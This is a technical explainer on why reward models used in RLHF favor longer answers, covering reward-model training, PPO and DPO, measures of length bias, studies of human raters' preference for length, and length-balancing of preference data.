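# Length-Balanced Preference Data and Why Reward Models Still Favor Longer Answers

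## How preference training works and how a preference for length is measured

A reward model gives each response a single score, after training on examples of which responses people liked. Developers use these scores in place of human judgments when they train a chatbot to write answers that people will like. Length bias is the tendency of a reward model to score a longer response higher when the added length does not make it better. If the score rises with length, the chatbot learns to write long answers. One group of remedies changes the training examples. The simplest of these is length balancing, which discards some examples until longer and shorter responses are preferred equally often at each difference in length.

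Preference training is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, producing the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. They then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimize the language model against the reward model. RLHF is now part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely a matter of style, and length is among the most visible features of style.

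### From preference pairs to a reward model

For example, a rater might see the prompt "How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk?" with two responses. One is eight words long: "Ten minutes, then put it in cold water." The other uses forty words to give the same advice and remark on how popular eggs are at breakfast. The rater reads both and picks the long one. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response make a preference pair.

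Preference labels can come from human judgments, forum votes or the instructions used to generate each response. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an early and detailed study of length in RLHF, used one dataset of each kind. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to open-ended questions. Stack pairs answers from the StackExchange technical forums, and the answer with more upvotes is labeled as chosen. RLCD is synthetic, with both responses in each pair written by a language model that is instructed to make one helpful and the other unhelpful.

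The reward model reads a prompt x and a response y and outputs a number, r(x, y). Most developers build it, as Lambert explains, from a language model with a small linear layer on top, which converts the network's internal state at the last token into the score. (Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.) The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison, turns two scores into a probability:

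P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices probable. For each pair it minimizes the loss

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

If the long egg answer scores 1.2 and the short one 0.4, the difference is 0.8. The model then gives the rater's choice, the long answer, a probability of 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the rater had picked the short answer, the same scores would have given a loss of 1.17, and training would have moved the two scores closer together.

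The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to the score of every possible answer to the egg question would leave the loss unchanged, so preference data determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. One common measure of length bias is sensitive to that constant. The loss also doesn't distinguish between reasons for a choice. The reward model can fit the preference for the long egg answer by rewarding friendliness, extra sentences or length itself, and only other pairs can rule out any of these explanations.

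### From a reward model to longer or shorter answers

A policy is the language model that developers train, or whose samples they select, to score highly on the reward model. The simplest way to use the reward is best-of-N, which requires no further training. The developer samples N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. With N = 8, the SFT model writes eight answers to the egg question and the reward model scores each one. Because only the order of the scores matters, if the score contains even a tiny bonus for length, the longer of two equally good answers ranks higher.

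Proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy itself. It samples responses, scores them, and shifts the policy in small steps toward the responses that scored well. Left alone, this process tends to drift into strange text that happens to score highly, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. With π for the policy and π₀ for the SFT model, the goal is to maximize

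average reward − β · KL(π, π₀)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the SFT model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximizes this expression has a known form:

π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The formula shows how a small preference in the reward can become a large one in the policy. Suppose two egg answers are equally likely under the SFT model and equally good, but the longer one's reward is 0.2 higher. The optimal policy writes the longer one 62% of the time with β = 0.4 and 88% of the time with β = 0.1. Real training moves the policy toward this optimum without fully reaching it. GRPO, a newer variant of PPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares their rewards.

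Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to train the policy on preference pairs with an ordinary classification loss and no reinforcement learning. The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, starts from the formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward:

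r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The prompt term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula because both responses answer the same prompt, which leaves a loss in terms of the policy's own probabilities. For the egg pair, DPO makes the long answer more likely relative to the short one than it was under the SFT model. The quantity β · log(π/π₀) serves as an implicit reward, which researchers can test for length bias like any other reward. Singhal and colleagues found that answers still grew longer without a separate reward model. After DPO, average length rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

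### Three claims about length

Discussions of length bias often conflate three claims: raters choose longer answers, longer answers are better, and a model rewards length itself. In the egg example, any one of these could be true while the other two are false.

Counting preference labels is enough to test whether raters tend to choose longer answers, and several studies have found that they do. But counting doesn't establish why they chose those answers. A rater may have picked the longer answer because it looked thorough or because it was pleasant to read.

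Whether a longer answer is better depends on what it says. A different forty-word reply might be longer because it adds useful information, such as a warning that the ten minutes start when the water boils and that eggs straight from the fridge need longer. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, propose a method for removing the link between length and reward, but they acknowledge that human preference may not be independent of length, since thorough explanations tend to be both longer and better liked. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, likewise conclude from earlier studies that part of the correlation between reward and length reflects real information.

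A reward model favors length itself when padding alone raises a response's score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, a 2026 paper on correcting reward models after training, defines this length bias as giving high scores to long responses whether or not they are helpful. The cleanest test changes the length while keeping the content fixed. Most published figures come from responses that differ in both, so they are weaker evidence of bias than they seem.

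The sign of a correlation can mislead for the same reason. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgments of harmlessness, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. They suggest that this is because short replies, such as refusals, are often harmless.

### What the measures show and miss

**Length-heuristic accuracy** is the share of preference pairs labeled correctly by always picking the longer response, and computing it requires no model. A value of 50% means that picking the longer response does no better than chance overall. Singhal and colleagues found 55.7% on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD, a modest skew toward longer responses in all three.

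The overall value can be 50% even if longer answers tend to win on how-to questions and lose on factual ones. A reward model that can distinguish the two types of question can still use length in both. The size of the skew also doesn't show how strongly a model trained on the data will respond to length. WebGPT had the smallest skew of the three datasets, but its reward model had the strongest correlation between length and reward across answers to the same prompt (0.72, compared with 0.67 for RLCD and 0.55 for Stack).

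Those last figures are **within-prompt correlations**. The researcher samples several responses to one prompt, correlates their lengths with their rewards, and averages the result over many prompts. Singhal and colleagues used eight responses per prompt, and Lamparth and colleagues used 64. Best-of-N and PPO both compare responses to the same prompt, so this correlation comes closest to what optimization acts on.

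This correlation still doesn't separate length from quality, since the longer answers among the eight about eggs may also be more useful. It also depends on which model wrote the samples. Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores of an ordinary reward model and found that reward rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in places dipped. The same reward model could therefore show a strong correlation on answers from a terse SFT model and almost none on answers from a wordy one.

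A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the effect. Dividing every reward by ten changes neither the correlation nor the best-of-N winner. It would change PPO's behavior considerably, because it has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying β by ten.

**Pooled correlation** puts responses to many prompts into one heap and correlates length with reward across all of them. It is easy to compute from an existing benchmark, but it can be near zero while the within-prompt correlation is as strong as possible. These invented scores show how:

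| Prompt | Shortest response | Middle response | Longest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling an egg | 50 tokens, reward 0.9 | 100 tokens, reward 1.2 | 150 tokens, reward 1.5 |
| Causes of the First World War | 150 tokens, reward 0.5 | 200 tokens, reward 0.8 | 250 tokens, reward 1.1 |

Within each prompt, every 50 extra tokens comes with 0.3 more reward, so the within-prompt correlation is +1. Across all six responses the correlation is zero, because the history answers as a group are longer and score lower. Best-of-3 would pick the longest answer for both prompts.

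If we add 0.4 to all three history scores, the differences within each prompt stay the same, so preference training is unaffected and best-of-3 makes the same picks. But the pooled correlation rises from 0 to 0.63. The error can also go the other way. If prompts that call for long answers happen to get high scores, the pooled correlation will be positive even for a reward model that ignores length within each prompt.

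This happens with real reward models. When Lamparth and colleagues applied a published length correction to five of them, the average size of the pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037, while the average size of the within-prompt correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Pooled figures are still used, however. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a pooled rank correlation of 0.369 on the benchmark RewardBench 2 for an Allen Institute reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For an Allen Institute model of the same size and family, Lamparth and colleagues measured a within-prompt correlation of −0.061. The two teams used different prompts, so the comparison is imperfect, but a reader who saw only one of the numbers could be wrong about whether the model favors longer or shorter answers.

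The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it scores the chosen response higher. **Split accuracy** is that share computed separately for pairs in which the chosen response is longer and pairs in which it is shorter. A rule that always picked the longer response would get 100% on the first group and 0% on the second.

Zhao and colleagues tested a standard reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model. It was right on 80.7% of pairs when the chosen response was longer and on 56.9% when the rejected response was longer. Its overall accuracy of 70.1% hid this gap, partly because the chosen response was longer in 58% of the test pairs. Their debiased model scored 73.6% and 65.7% on the two groups, which reduced the gap from 24 points to 8 and left overall accuracy nearly unchanged at 69.8%. With Gemma2-9B as the base, the standard model's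 accuracy was below chance, at 47.6%, when the rejected response was longer.

A gap in a reward model's accuracy between pairs where the longer answer won and pairs where the shorter answer won suggests a preference for length but doesn't prove it. If raters wrongly favored a padded answer, a reward model that correctly prefers the other answer is marked wrong. Pairs where the shorter answer won may also be harder to judge for reasons unrelated to length.

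**Length-controlled win rate** applies to the finished policy. AlpacaEval, a common benchmark, has a model answer 805 instructions and asks a strong language model to judge each answer against one from a fixed baseline model. The judge has a length bias of its own. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected for it with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from three terms:

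P(model wins) = logistic(model term + φ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term)

The model term measures the model's overall quality, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The coefficient φ measures how much the judge's choice moves with length, and the tanh function limits the extra effect of very large length differences. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted wins to estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

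To test the correction, they told the baseline model to be either concise or as detailed as possible and compared its answers with its own standard ones. The raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while the length-controlled win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, length control raised the win rate's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

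The length-controlled win rate still depends somewhat on length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a single model's rate moved between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed. The method can also be gamed. When Dubois and colleagues cut all but the best of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, an early version of the correction attributed the losses to brevity and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on φ reduced that to 12.2%. A change in this win rate also does not identify its cause, which may be a better reward model, smoother optimization, or a shift to answer lengths at which the correction is more favorable.

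### Where the bias could arise

A policy's overly long answers can come from the labels, the reward model's learning, or the optimization that follows. Length balancing acts on the labels, so any excess length that remains after balancing is evidence about the other two.

Suppose first that **the labels** are the source. Raters chose longer answers more often, and the reward model reproduced what it was shown. Balancing should then remove most of the bias. Imagine a reward model that can use nothing but length, with a score of w times the number of tokens. In a balanced dataset, every pair in which the longer response wins by d tokens has a counterpart in which it loses by d tokens. The loss on the two together is

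log(1 + e^(−wd)) + log(1 + e^(wd))

At w = 0 this loss is 1.39, its minimum, and at wd = 1 it is 1.63. Rewarding or penalizing length makes the fit worse. If this is right, balancing should reduce the within-prompt correlation to the part that quality explains, narrow the gap in split accuracy, and keep the policy from writing longer answers without reason. Accuracy on the original, unbalanced test set may drop somewhat, because length helped predict those labels.

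The argument changes if the reward model can also detect quality. If longer responses in the balanced set are better on average but win only half the time, the best-fitting reward increases with quality and decreases with length. The label account therefore allows for overcorrection, in which the reward model scores shorter responses higher even when the longer one is better.

If **reward-model learning** is the source, some length bias should remain after balancing. A learner can favor one pattern over others that fit the training data equally well, which is called inductive bias, and length may be easy for a language model to learn. The within-prompt correlation would then stay above what quality can explain, even with length-heuristic accuracy at exactly 50%. The size of the bias should depend more on the base model and on how hard the other features of a good answer are to learn than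 on how skewed the labels were before balancing.

Even when a dataset is balanced for length overall, length can still predict the preferred answer within particular kinds of question, as in the how-to and factual example. A reward model that picks up such a pattern is still learning from its labels. Attributing a preference for length to the learner therefore requires checking the balance within question types as well.

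If **optimization** makes answers longer, the reward model may look nearly neutral about length on ordinary responses while the policy's answers keep growing. They should grow more under stronger optimization, meaning a larger N in best-of-N or a smaller β in PPO. Optimization could amplify a small length preference that remains in the reward model, as in the example where a bonus of 0.2 turned an even split into 88%. It could also lengthen answers without any such preference. In DPO, this might happen because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and a longer response contributes more terms. Optimizing against a reward known to have no length preference would distinguish the two explanations, because answers would then grow only if the algorithm itself lengthens them.

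The three sources can also act together. If the within-prompt correlation, measured on the same sampled responses, fell by half after balancing, that would fit a bias that came partly from the labels and partly from the learner. If the policy then lengthened its answers as much as before, optimization would have to account for the rest of the lengthening.

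## How much human raters favor longer answers

Human raters account for only part of the skew toward longer responses in the three datasets Singhal and colleagues used. Only one of the datasets, WebGPT, contains direct comparisons by people.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Preference pairs | Average response | Longer response chosen | Length bonus that fits the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
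| WebGPT | Human raters | 19,600 | 169 tokens | 55.7% | 0.23 |
| Stack | Upvotes on StackExchange | 100,000 | 236 tokens | 59.6% | 0.39 |
| RLCD | Instructions to a language model | 40,000 | 45 tokens | 63.1% | 0.54 |

The last column expresses the skew as a difference in reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that could detect only which of two responses is longer would fit the labels best by scoring the longer one higher by log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the length-heuristic accuracy. For WebGPT this difference is 0.23, close to the bonus of 0.2 that shifted the policy toward the longer egg answer.

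Stack's upvotes also depend on how early someone posted an answer and how many people saw it. For RLCD, nobody compared the responses, and the label records only which instruction the language model received. RLCD's 63.1% is the largest skew of the three, but it isn't evidence about human raters because it shows only that this model wrote more when instructed to be helpful.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) examined 14 widely used preference datasets and found that chosen responses were generally longer than rejected ones. They attribute this to human labelers' preference for detail. But the datasets include a collection of Reddit posts, a corpus that pairs human answers with ChatGPT's, and a dataset designed around GPT-4, so much of the length difference may have other causes.

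### Length and the content that comes with it

Even WebGPT's 55.7% win rate for longer answers doesn't show that raters reward length. Raters who always pick the better answer would produce the same rate if the longer answer were better in 55.7% of pairs. Biased raters could also produce it when the longer answer is better in exactly half the pairs. If they pick the better answer 75.7% of the time when it is longer but only 64.3% of the time when it is shorter, they choose the longer, worse answer in 35.7% of the latter pairs. Longer answers then win (75.7 + 35.7) / 2 = 55.7% of the time overall. A 50% win rate could also hide a bias toward length if the shorter answers were better on average.

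Hu and colleagues propose a way to separate length from the content that comes with it. They split the quality of a response into desirability and information mass. Desirability is the probability that a judge would accept the response. It depends on such things as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which they measure with conditional entropy, and it tends to grow with length. Their central assumption is that

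quality is proportional to desirability + information mass

If this is right, a longer answer wins because it contains more information, and extra words that add none should not help.

Hu and colleagues tested this in their main experiments with GPT-4 as the judge, not people. GPT-4 also wrote both the standard answers and the altered ones compared with them. To lower desirability while keeping information mass about the same, they told GPT-4 to be biased, illogical or toxic, or to fill its answers with broad and unrelated details. Each kind of altered answer lost to the standard ones most of the time. In another test, they pasted the same answer three times, which tripled its length without adding information. The tripled answers won less than half of their comparisons.

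To change information mass, Hu and colleagues asked for either concise or detailed answers and set no condition on desirability. On AlpacaEval, the concise answers won 16.0% of comparisons with the standard ones, and the detailed answers won 65.8%. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for answers in fixed length ranges, the win rate rose from 20.7% for answers under 200 words to 71.2% for 600 to 800 words, then fell to 67.0% for 800 to 1,000 words. The entropy measure kept rising, so they suggest that very long answers lose desirability, for example by becoming less consistent.

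The repetition test is good evidence that GPT-4 does not choose longer text regardless of content. It is weaker evidence against a small bonus for length, because an answer that appears three times has an obvious defect that could outweigh the bonus. The split is also partly circular because Hu and colleagues didn't measure desirability separately from the judge's choices. When an answer with the same entropy loses, they can always attribute the loss to lower desirability.

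A smaller study used 25 human raters, all professionals or researchers in the technology industry who knew language models well. They judged short answers more harshly than GPT-4 did, preferring the concise answer to the standard one only 10.8% of the time and the detailed answer 61.6% of the time. When the competing answers were of similar length, these figures moved closer to an even split, at 29.6% and 56.0%. Length appears to have had a sizable effect here, but the result did not carry over to other models. Matching the lengths raised the concise answers' win rate only from 5.7% to 7.2% when Llama 3 70B wrote the answers, and lowered it from 9.2% to 8.6% when Qwen1.5 72B did. Asking for a concise answer also changes which points the model includes, so the raters may have been reacting to missing content rather than to length.

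### Human votes after adjusting for length

Another approach is to estimate statistically how much length contributes to people's choices, without changing the answers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* because their trained models wrote longer summaries than the reference ones, and labelers preferred longer summaries within the task's limit of 24 to 48 tokens. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts the labeler's choice from which models wrote the summaries and the log ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting the log ratio to zero gives the predicted choice between summaries of equal length. The model trained on human feedback beat the supervised baseline at all lengths, so its advantage did not come only from writing longer summaries.

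A longer summary usually covers more of the original text, so a labeler who prefers it may just be following the instructions. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes a different instruction, which asked labelers to judge how well each summary used its own length. Given one summary of 100 tokens and another of 200, they reported which made better use of the tokens it had. Under this instruction, length had no significant effect on judged quality. The study had no comparison group without the instruction, and it used books instead of the short texts of the earlier work, but it suggests that the wording of the task can change how much length affects ratings.

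Chatbot Arena provides evidence from people who write their own questions and vote between two anonymous models. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added style to the Bradley-Terry regression that produces the leaderboard. It measured the difference in length between answers A and B as

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

and then normalized the result. By this measure 20 tokens against 40 is a large difference, while 500 against 520 is almost none. The regression also included the numbers of headers, lists and bold elements. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, while the other three ranged from 0.019 to 0.031. If the normalized unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer that is longer by one unit has about a 56% chance of beating an otherwise equal rival. Controlling for length alone moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 15th.

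The estimate has been fairly stable. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an April 2025 update by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, also controlled for emojis and emotional tone, and the length coefficient was still 0.238. But controlling for more style features does not separate length from substance. As LMSYS points out, an answer that explains its reasoning step by step may be both longer and better, and the length coefficient would then include part of the effect of quality.

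The raw differences can be much larger. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers comparisons that users made during ordinary chats. A response that was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, while one that was 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also favored responses that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a wait with careful thought, but acknowledges that something missing from the regression could explain both results. People probably don't enjoy waiting, so the coefficient for length may also reflect something other than a preference for long text.

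*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) contains the most detailed analysis of individual ratings. It uses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, so the researchers could compare one person's ratings of several answers to the same question. They held constant which model wrote the answer, its position on the screen and eleven other features of the text. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others then received 5.56 more points. This was the strongest association of any feature, ahead of similarity to the prompt (3.69 points) and lists and headings (1.93). Later in the conversations, when people chose between two answers by the same model, the association with length was smaller but still clear, at 1.84 points.

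People also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, and as covering more viewpoints. The density of numbers and names in an answer, which Chen and colleagues had chosen as a proxy for informativeness, had almost no relation to how informative people found it. Raters may therefore use length as a quick sign that an answer is informative. But an answer twice as long at the same density contains twice as many facts, so raters who want more facts would also produce this result.

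People differed in how much they cared about length. In written comments, 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and 7% asked for shorter ones. Both figures are undercounts because the automatic coding caught only about a fifth of such requests. Participants who asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, so the comments reflected real differences between people. A reward model trained on everyone's pooled labels learns something closer to the average preference.

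### Experiments that change the length

Adjusting for length after the fact can't show what raters would do if only the length changed. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by constructing counterfactual pairs. They studied five features of language-model writing: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. For length, they had GPT-4o answer 100 single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena.

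The researchers used a method called RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), which rewrites each answer twice and compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. GPT-4o first made the answer longer, then rewrote the longer version to make it shorter, with instructions to change nothing else each time. A language model's rewrite may differ from the original in ways unrelated to length, such as smoother phrasing or a changed tone. If rewriting introduces similar changes each time, they cancel out when the two rewrites are compared, and the remaining difference should be mostly length.

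Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. Four reward models scored the same pairs. On these questions, the human majority preferred the verbose version only 33.7% of the time, while the reward models gave it the higher score 60.1% of the time on average.

The human figure is based on only 89 pairs, those left after removing ties and pairs on which all three raters differed, so its margin of error is roughly ten percentage points. The raters also agreed less about length than about any other feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues count a unanimous vote as full agreement and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. The average for length was 71.9%, so only about 14 of the 89 votes were unanimous. As a group, the raters tended to prefer the shorter version, but many individuals did not.

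The paper's best-known comparison is less useful here because it averages over all five features. The average correlation between the features and preferences was −0.12 for humans and +0.36 for reward models. The gap between humans and reward models was small for list-like structure and large for vagueness and jargon, so neither average is a reliable estimate of the correlation for length.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points in the opposite direction. The researchers asked practicing lawyers to compare legal drafts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at intermediate, good and excellent levels of quality. The draft meant to be better was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, and the lawyers chose it 66.9% of the time. To separate the effects of quality and length, the researchers ran a second experiment.

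The researchers kept each excellent draft and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than the excellent draft by as much as it had been shorter. For example, if the excellent draft had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version would have about 2,000. Twelve of the original lawyers made 300 judgments on pairs they had previously seen with the shorter version. Their preference for the excellent draft fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 11 to 41 percentage points, so the direction of the effect is clear but its size is uncertain.

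Yang and colleagues estimate the part that goes with length by assuming that reversing the lengths reverses only that part. With Q for the advantage from everything else and L for the advantage that goes with length:

before = 50% + Q + L = 70.3%

after = 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

This gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points. About two-thirds of the excellent drafts' original advantage was associated with length, and at equal lengths they would have won an estimated 57% of the time. The amount of extra text seemed to matter little. In the original comparisons, lawyers chose the better draft 64.0% of the time when the length gap was smallest (under about 340 words) and 65.7% when it was largest (over about 960). They may have responded more to which draft was longer than to how much longer it was.

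The calculation rests on a strong assumption, because a model that has to write twice as many words will probably add analysis as well as padding, and a lawyer who values the added analysis has no length bias. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish a preference for length from a preference for more analysis. The difference in method may also explain why their raters rewarded length while those of Bharadwaj and colleagues did not. The lawyers read new drafts that could include new points, on tasks where missing an issue can have serious consequences. The other raters read short answers to one-sentence questions, which a model had lengthened under instructions to add no new content. Neither study shows how lawyers would judge a draft made longer by padding alone.

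### What the labels can and cannot explain

These results are compatible if raters like answers that contain more information and dislike padding. In ordinary preference pairs, the longer answer often does contain more information, so it wins somewhat more than half the time. A reward model can learn to favor length from such labels even if every label is correct, because rewarding length also fits them. The model may then prefer padded answers even if every rater who produced its training data disliked padding.

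The gap between 60.1% and 33.7% shows that reward models differ from human judgment on padded answers, but it doesn't rule out the labels as a cause. Even if no rater made a mistake, the labels may contain too few pairs in which the longer answer isn't the more informative one.

Length alone may also not explain the gap. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate their method with a question about the benefits of exercise. The short answer says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one mentions jogging, cycling, thirty minutes a day and cortisol levels, and it uses the phrase "muscular fortification". It is more informative but also more technical and harder to read. People may have rejected it for its clumsy style, while the reward models may have scored it higher for its details or technical vocabulary. Rewriting twice does not remove these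 differences, because they come from the lengthening and not from rewriting itself.

A check of the training data makes it less likely that the reward models favor longer answers simply because the labels did. All four models were trained on a collection called Skywork. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues found about the same correlation between length and the preference labels as in their own experiment, where people mostly chose the shorter answer. The sample is small and may not represent the full collection, but if it does, the reward models came to prefer the verbose versions even though the labels did not favor longer responses overall. They could have learned to prefer length in certain kinds of question, or to prefer another feature that the longer rewrites happened to share. Jargon is one candidate, since a response that contained it was chosen 54.4% of the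 time when the other response in the Skywork pair did not.

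## How length balancing changes the training data

To balance a dataset by length, Singhal and colleagues compare the wins of longer and shorter responses separately at each size of length difference. For every preference pair they compute

d = tokens in the chosen response − tokens in the rejected response

For each preference pair, let d be the chosen response's length in tokens minus the rejected response's length, so d is positive if the longer response won and negative if the shorter one did. Length balancing sorts the pairs by d into bins 10 tokens wide and matches each bin with its mirror image, so that pairs with d between 50 and 60 go with pairs between −60 and −50. If one of the two bins holds more pairs, the method subsamples it until the counts are equal.

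Suppose one response is 50 to 60 tokens longer than the other in 500 pairs, and the longer response wins 300 of them. Balancing drops 100 of those 300 pairs and keeps the 200 that the shorter response won, so the longer response wins exactly half of the remaining 400. If shorter responses had won more often in this range, the same rule would have dropped some of their wins instead.

Matching bin by bin is stricter than matching totals. Imagine 100 pairs in which the chosen response is 80 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 100 in which it is 20 tokens shorter. Length-heuristic accuracy is 50%, but the chosen responses are 30 tokens longer on average, and a reward that rises slightly with length fits these labels better than one that doesn't depend on length. The same problem can occur inside a single wide bin.

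Very narrow bins, by contrast, waste data because balancing discards pairs to correct chance imbalances. If a bin and its mirror image together hold ten pairs and neither length has a real advantage, one side will usually have more wins by chance, and balancing will drop about 25% of the pairs on average. With 500 pairs, the expected loss is under 4%. Large length differences are usually rarer than small ones, so this waste mostly affects the pairs that differ most in length.

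### Variants and production recipes

At least one deployed chatbot was trained with essentially the same procedure. In *ChatGLM-RLHF*, Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) describe how they trained ChatGLM, which mainly serves Chinese speakers through a public website and mobile apps. They trained their reward model on 221,866 human comparisons of responses that averaged 268 tokens. They sorted the pairs into buckets by absolute length difference, then balanced each bucket so that the better response was longer as often as it was shorter.

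A bucket of this kind is one of Singhal and colleagues' bins merged with its mirror image. Hou and colleagues note that finer buckets reduce length bias more, but they don't specify a width. They also don't say whether they dropped the surplus pairs or repeated the scarcer ones. Both methods give the same proportions, but repetition keeps every pair and trains the reward model on some labels more than once.

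**Partial balancing** reduces the skew without necessarily removing it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, use small reward models to decide which pairs are worth keeping for DPO. They were concerned that length bias in these models would influence the selection. To train them, they split the pairs into two groups, according to whether the chosen response was at least as long as the rejected one. With f for the share of pairs in which it was, they sample the groups so that this share becomes

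new share = e^(f/τ) / (e^(f/τ) + e^((1−f)/τ))

The temperature τ controls how even the mix is. If f is 60%, a temperature of 1 gives 55% and a temperature of 5 gives 51%. A temperature of 0.25 gives 69%, which is more skewed than the original data. In this example, τ must be above about 0.49 to make the mix more balanced. The method also has no bins, so the longer responses may still win by large margins and lose by small ones.

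Zhang and colleagues train these reward models on only 30% of the available pairs. They would leave out most pairs anyway, so length balancing removes little or no additional data. They also used the whole selection method on 30,000 pairs for Taobao Live, a shopping service where sellers stream video and a language model writes their sales scripts.

They combine the sampling with a length penalty. They subtract a fixed amount per token of length difference from the difference between the two scores, both during training and when they use the trained model. In principle the two subtractions cancel out, because the reward model can offset the first by raising its scores by the same amount per token, and the second then removes exactly that increase. The penalty can therefore have an effect only if training stops before the model has fully offset it.

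**Keeping only pairs of similar length** is another option. Large length differences are common in modern preference data, much of which is written by language models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes length control for the pairs used in DPO. Before filtering, the chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the pairs judged by a GPT model. In a second set, which paired responses of deliberately different quality, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the pairs.

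Filtering for pairs of similar length doesn't remove the skew toward longer responses among the pairs that remain. Suppose the remaining pairs differ by 20 tokens and the longer response wins 55% of them. The log-odds of 55% are 0.20, or 0.01 per token of extra length. A reward model that extended this slope to a response 500 tokens longer than its rival would score it 5 points higher, giving it a win probability above 99%. The filter has removed the pairs that could have corrected this extrapolation, so filtering is safer when combined with balancing.

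Some methods instead **remove pairs that length predicts too well**. The crudest version would drop every pair in which the longer response won. In the bin above, that would remove 300 pairs and leave the 200 in which the shorter response won, so the reward model would learn to favor shorter responses.

Singhal and colleagues tested a subtler version, which they call confidence-based truncation. They first trained an ordinary reward model for several epochs, or passes through the data. For each pair, they recorded the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, averaged over every epoch but the first. They then trained a new reward model on the roughly half of pairs where the original model had low confidence.

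In most of the pairs that were easy for the original model, the longer response was labeled better, so dropping easy pairs removes many examples that support the rule that longer is better. But it also removes pairs in which one answer is obviously better for other reasons. In most of the pairs that the model got confidently wrong, it ranked the longer response higher but the shorter one was labeled better. These pairs are the strongest counterexamples to the length rule, and a filter that drops confident mistakes along with confident successes removes them.

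These methods all use existing comparisons. *RRM* (2024) and *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (2025) add synthetic pairs.

### What dropping pairs does to the reward

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that perfectly fits its training data reproduces the log-odds that one response beats the other, so we can calculate exactly how balancing affects such a model.

Consider any particular type of pair in the bin with 300 and 200 wins, such as those in which the longer response contains a useful extra fact. Balancing keeps two-thirds of the longer responses' wins and all of their losses, regardless of what the responses contain. The odds that the longer response wins therefore fall to two-thirds of their former value for every type of pair in the bin:

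new log-odds = old log-odds − log(300 / 200) = old log-odds − 0.41

In general, balancing subtracts the log-odds for the bin as a whole, regardless of why the longer responses won. If they won partly because they contained better information, balancing subtracts that part of their advantage too.

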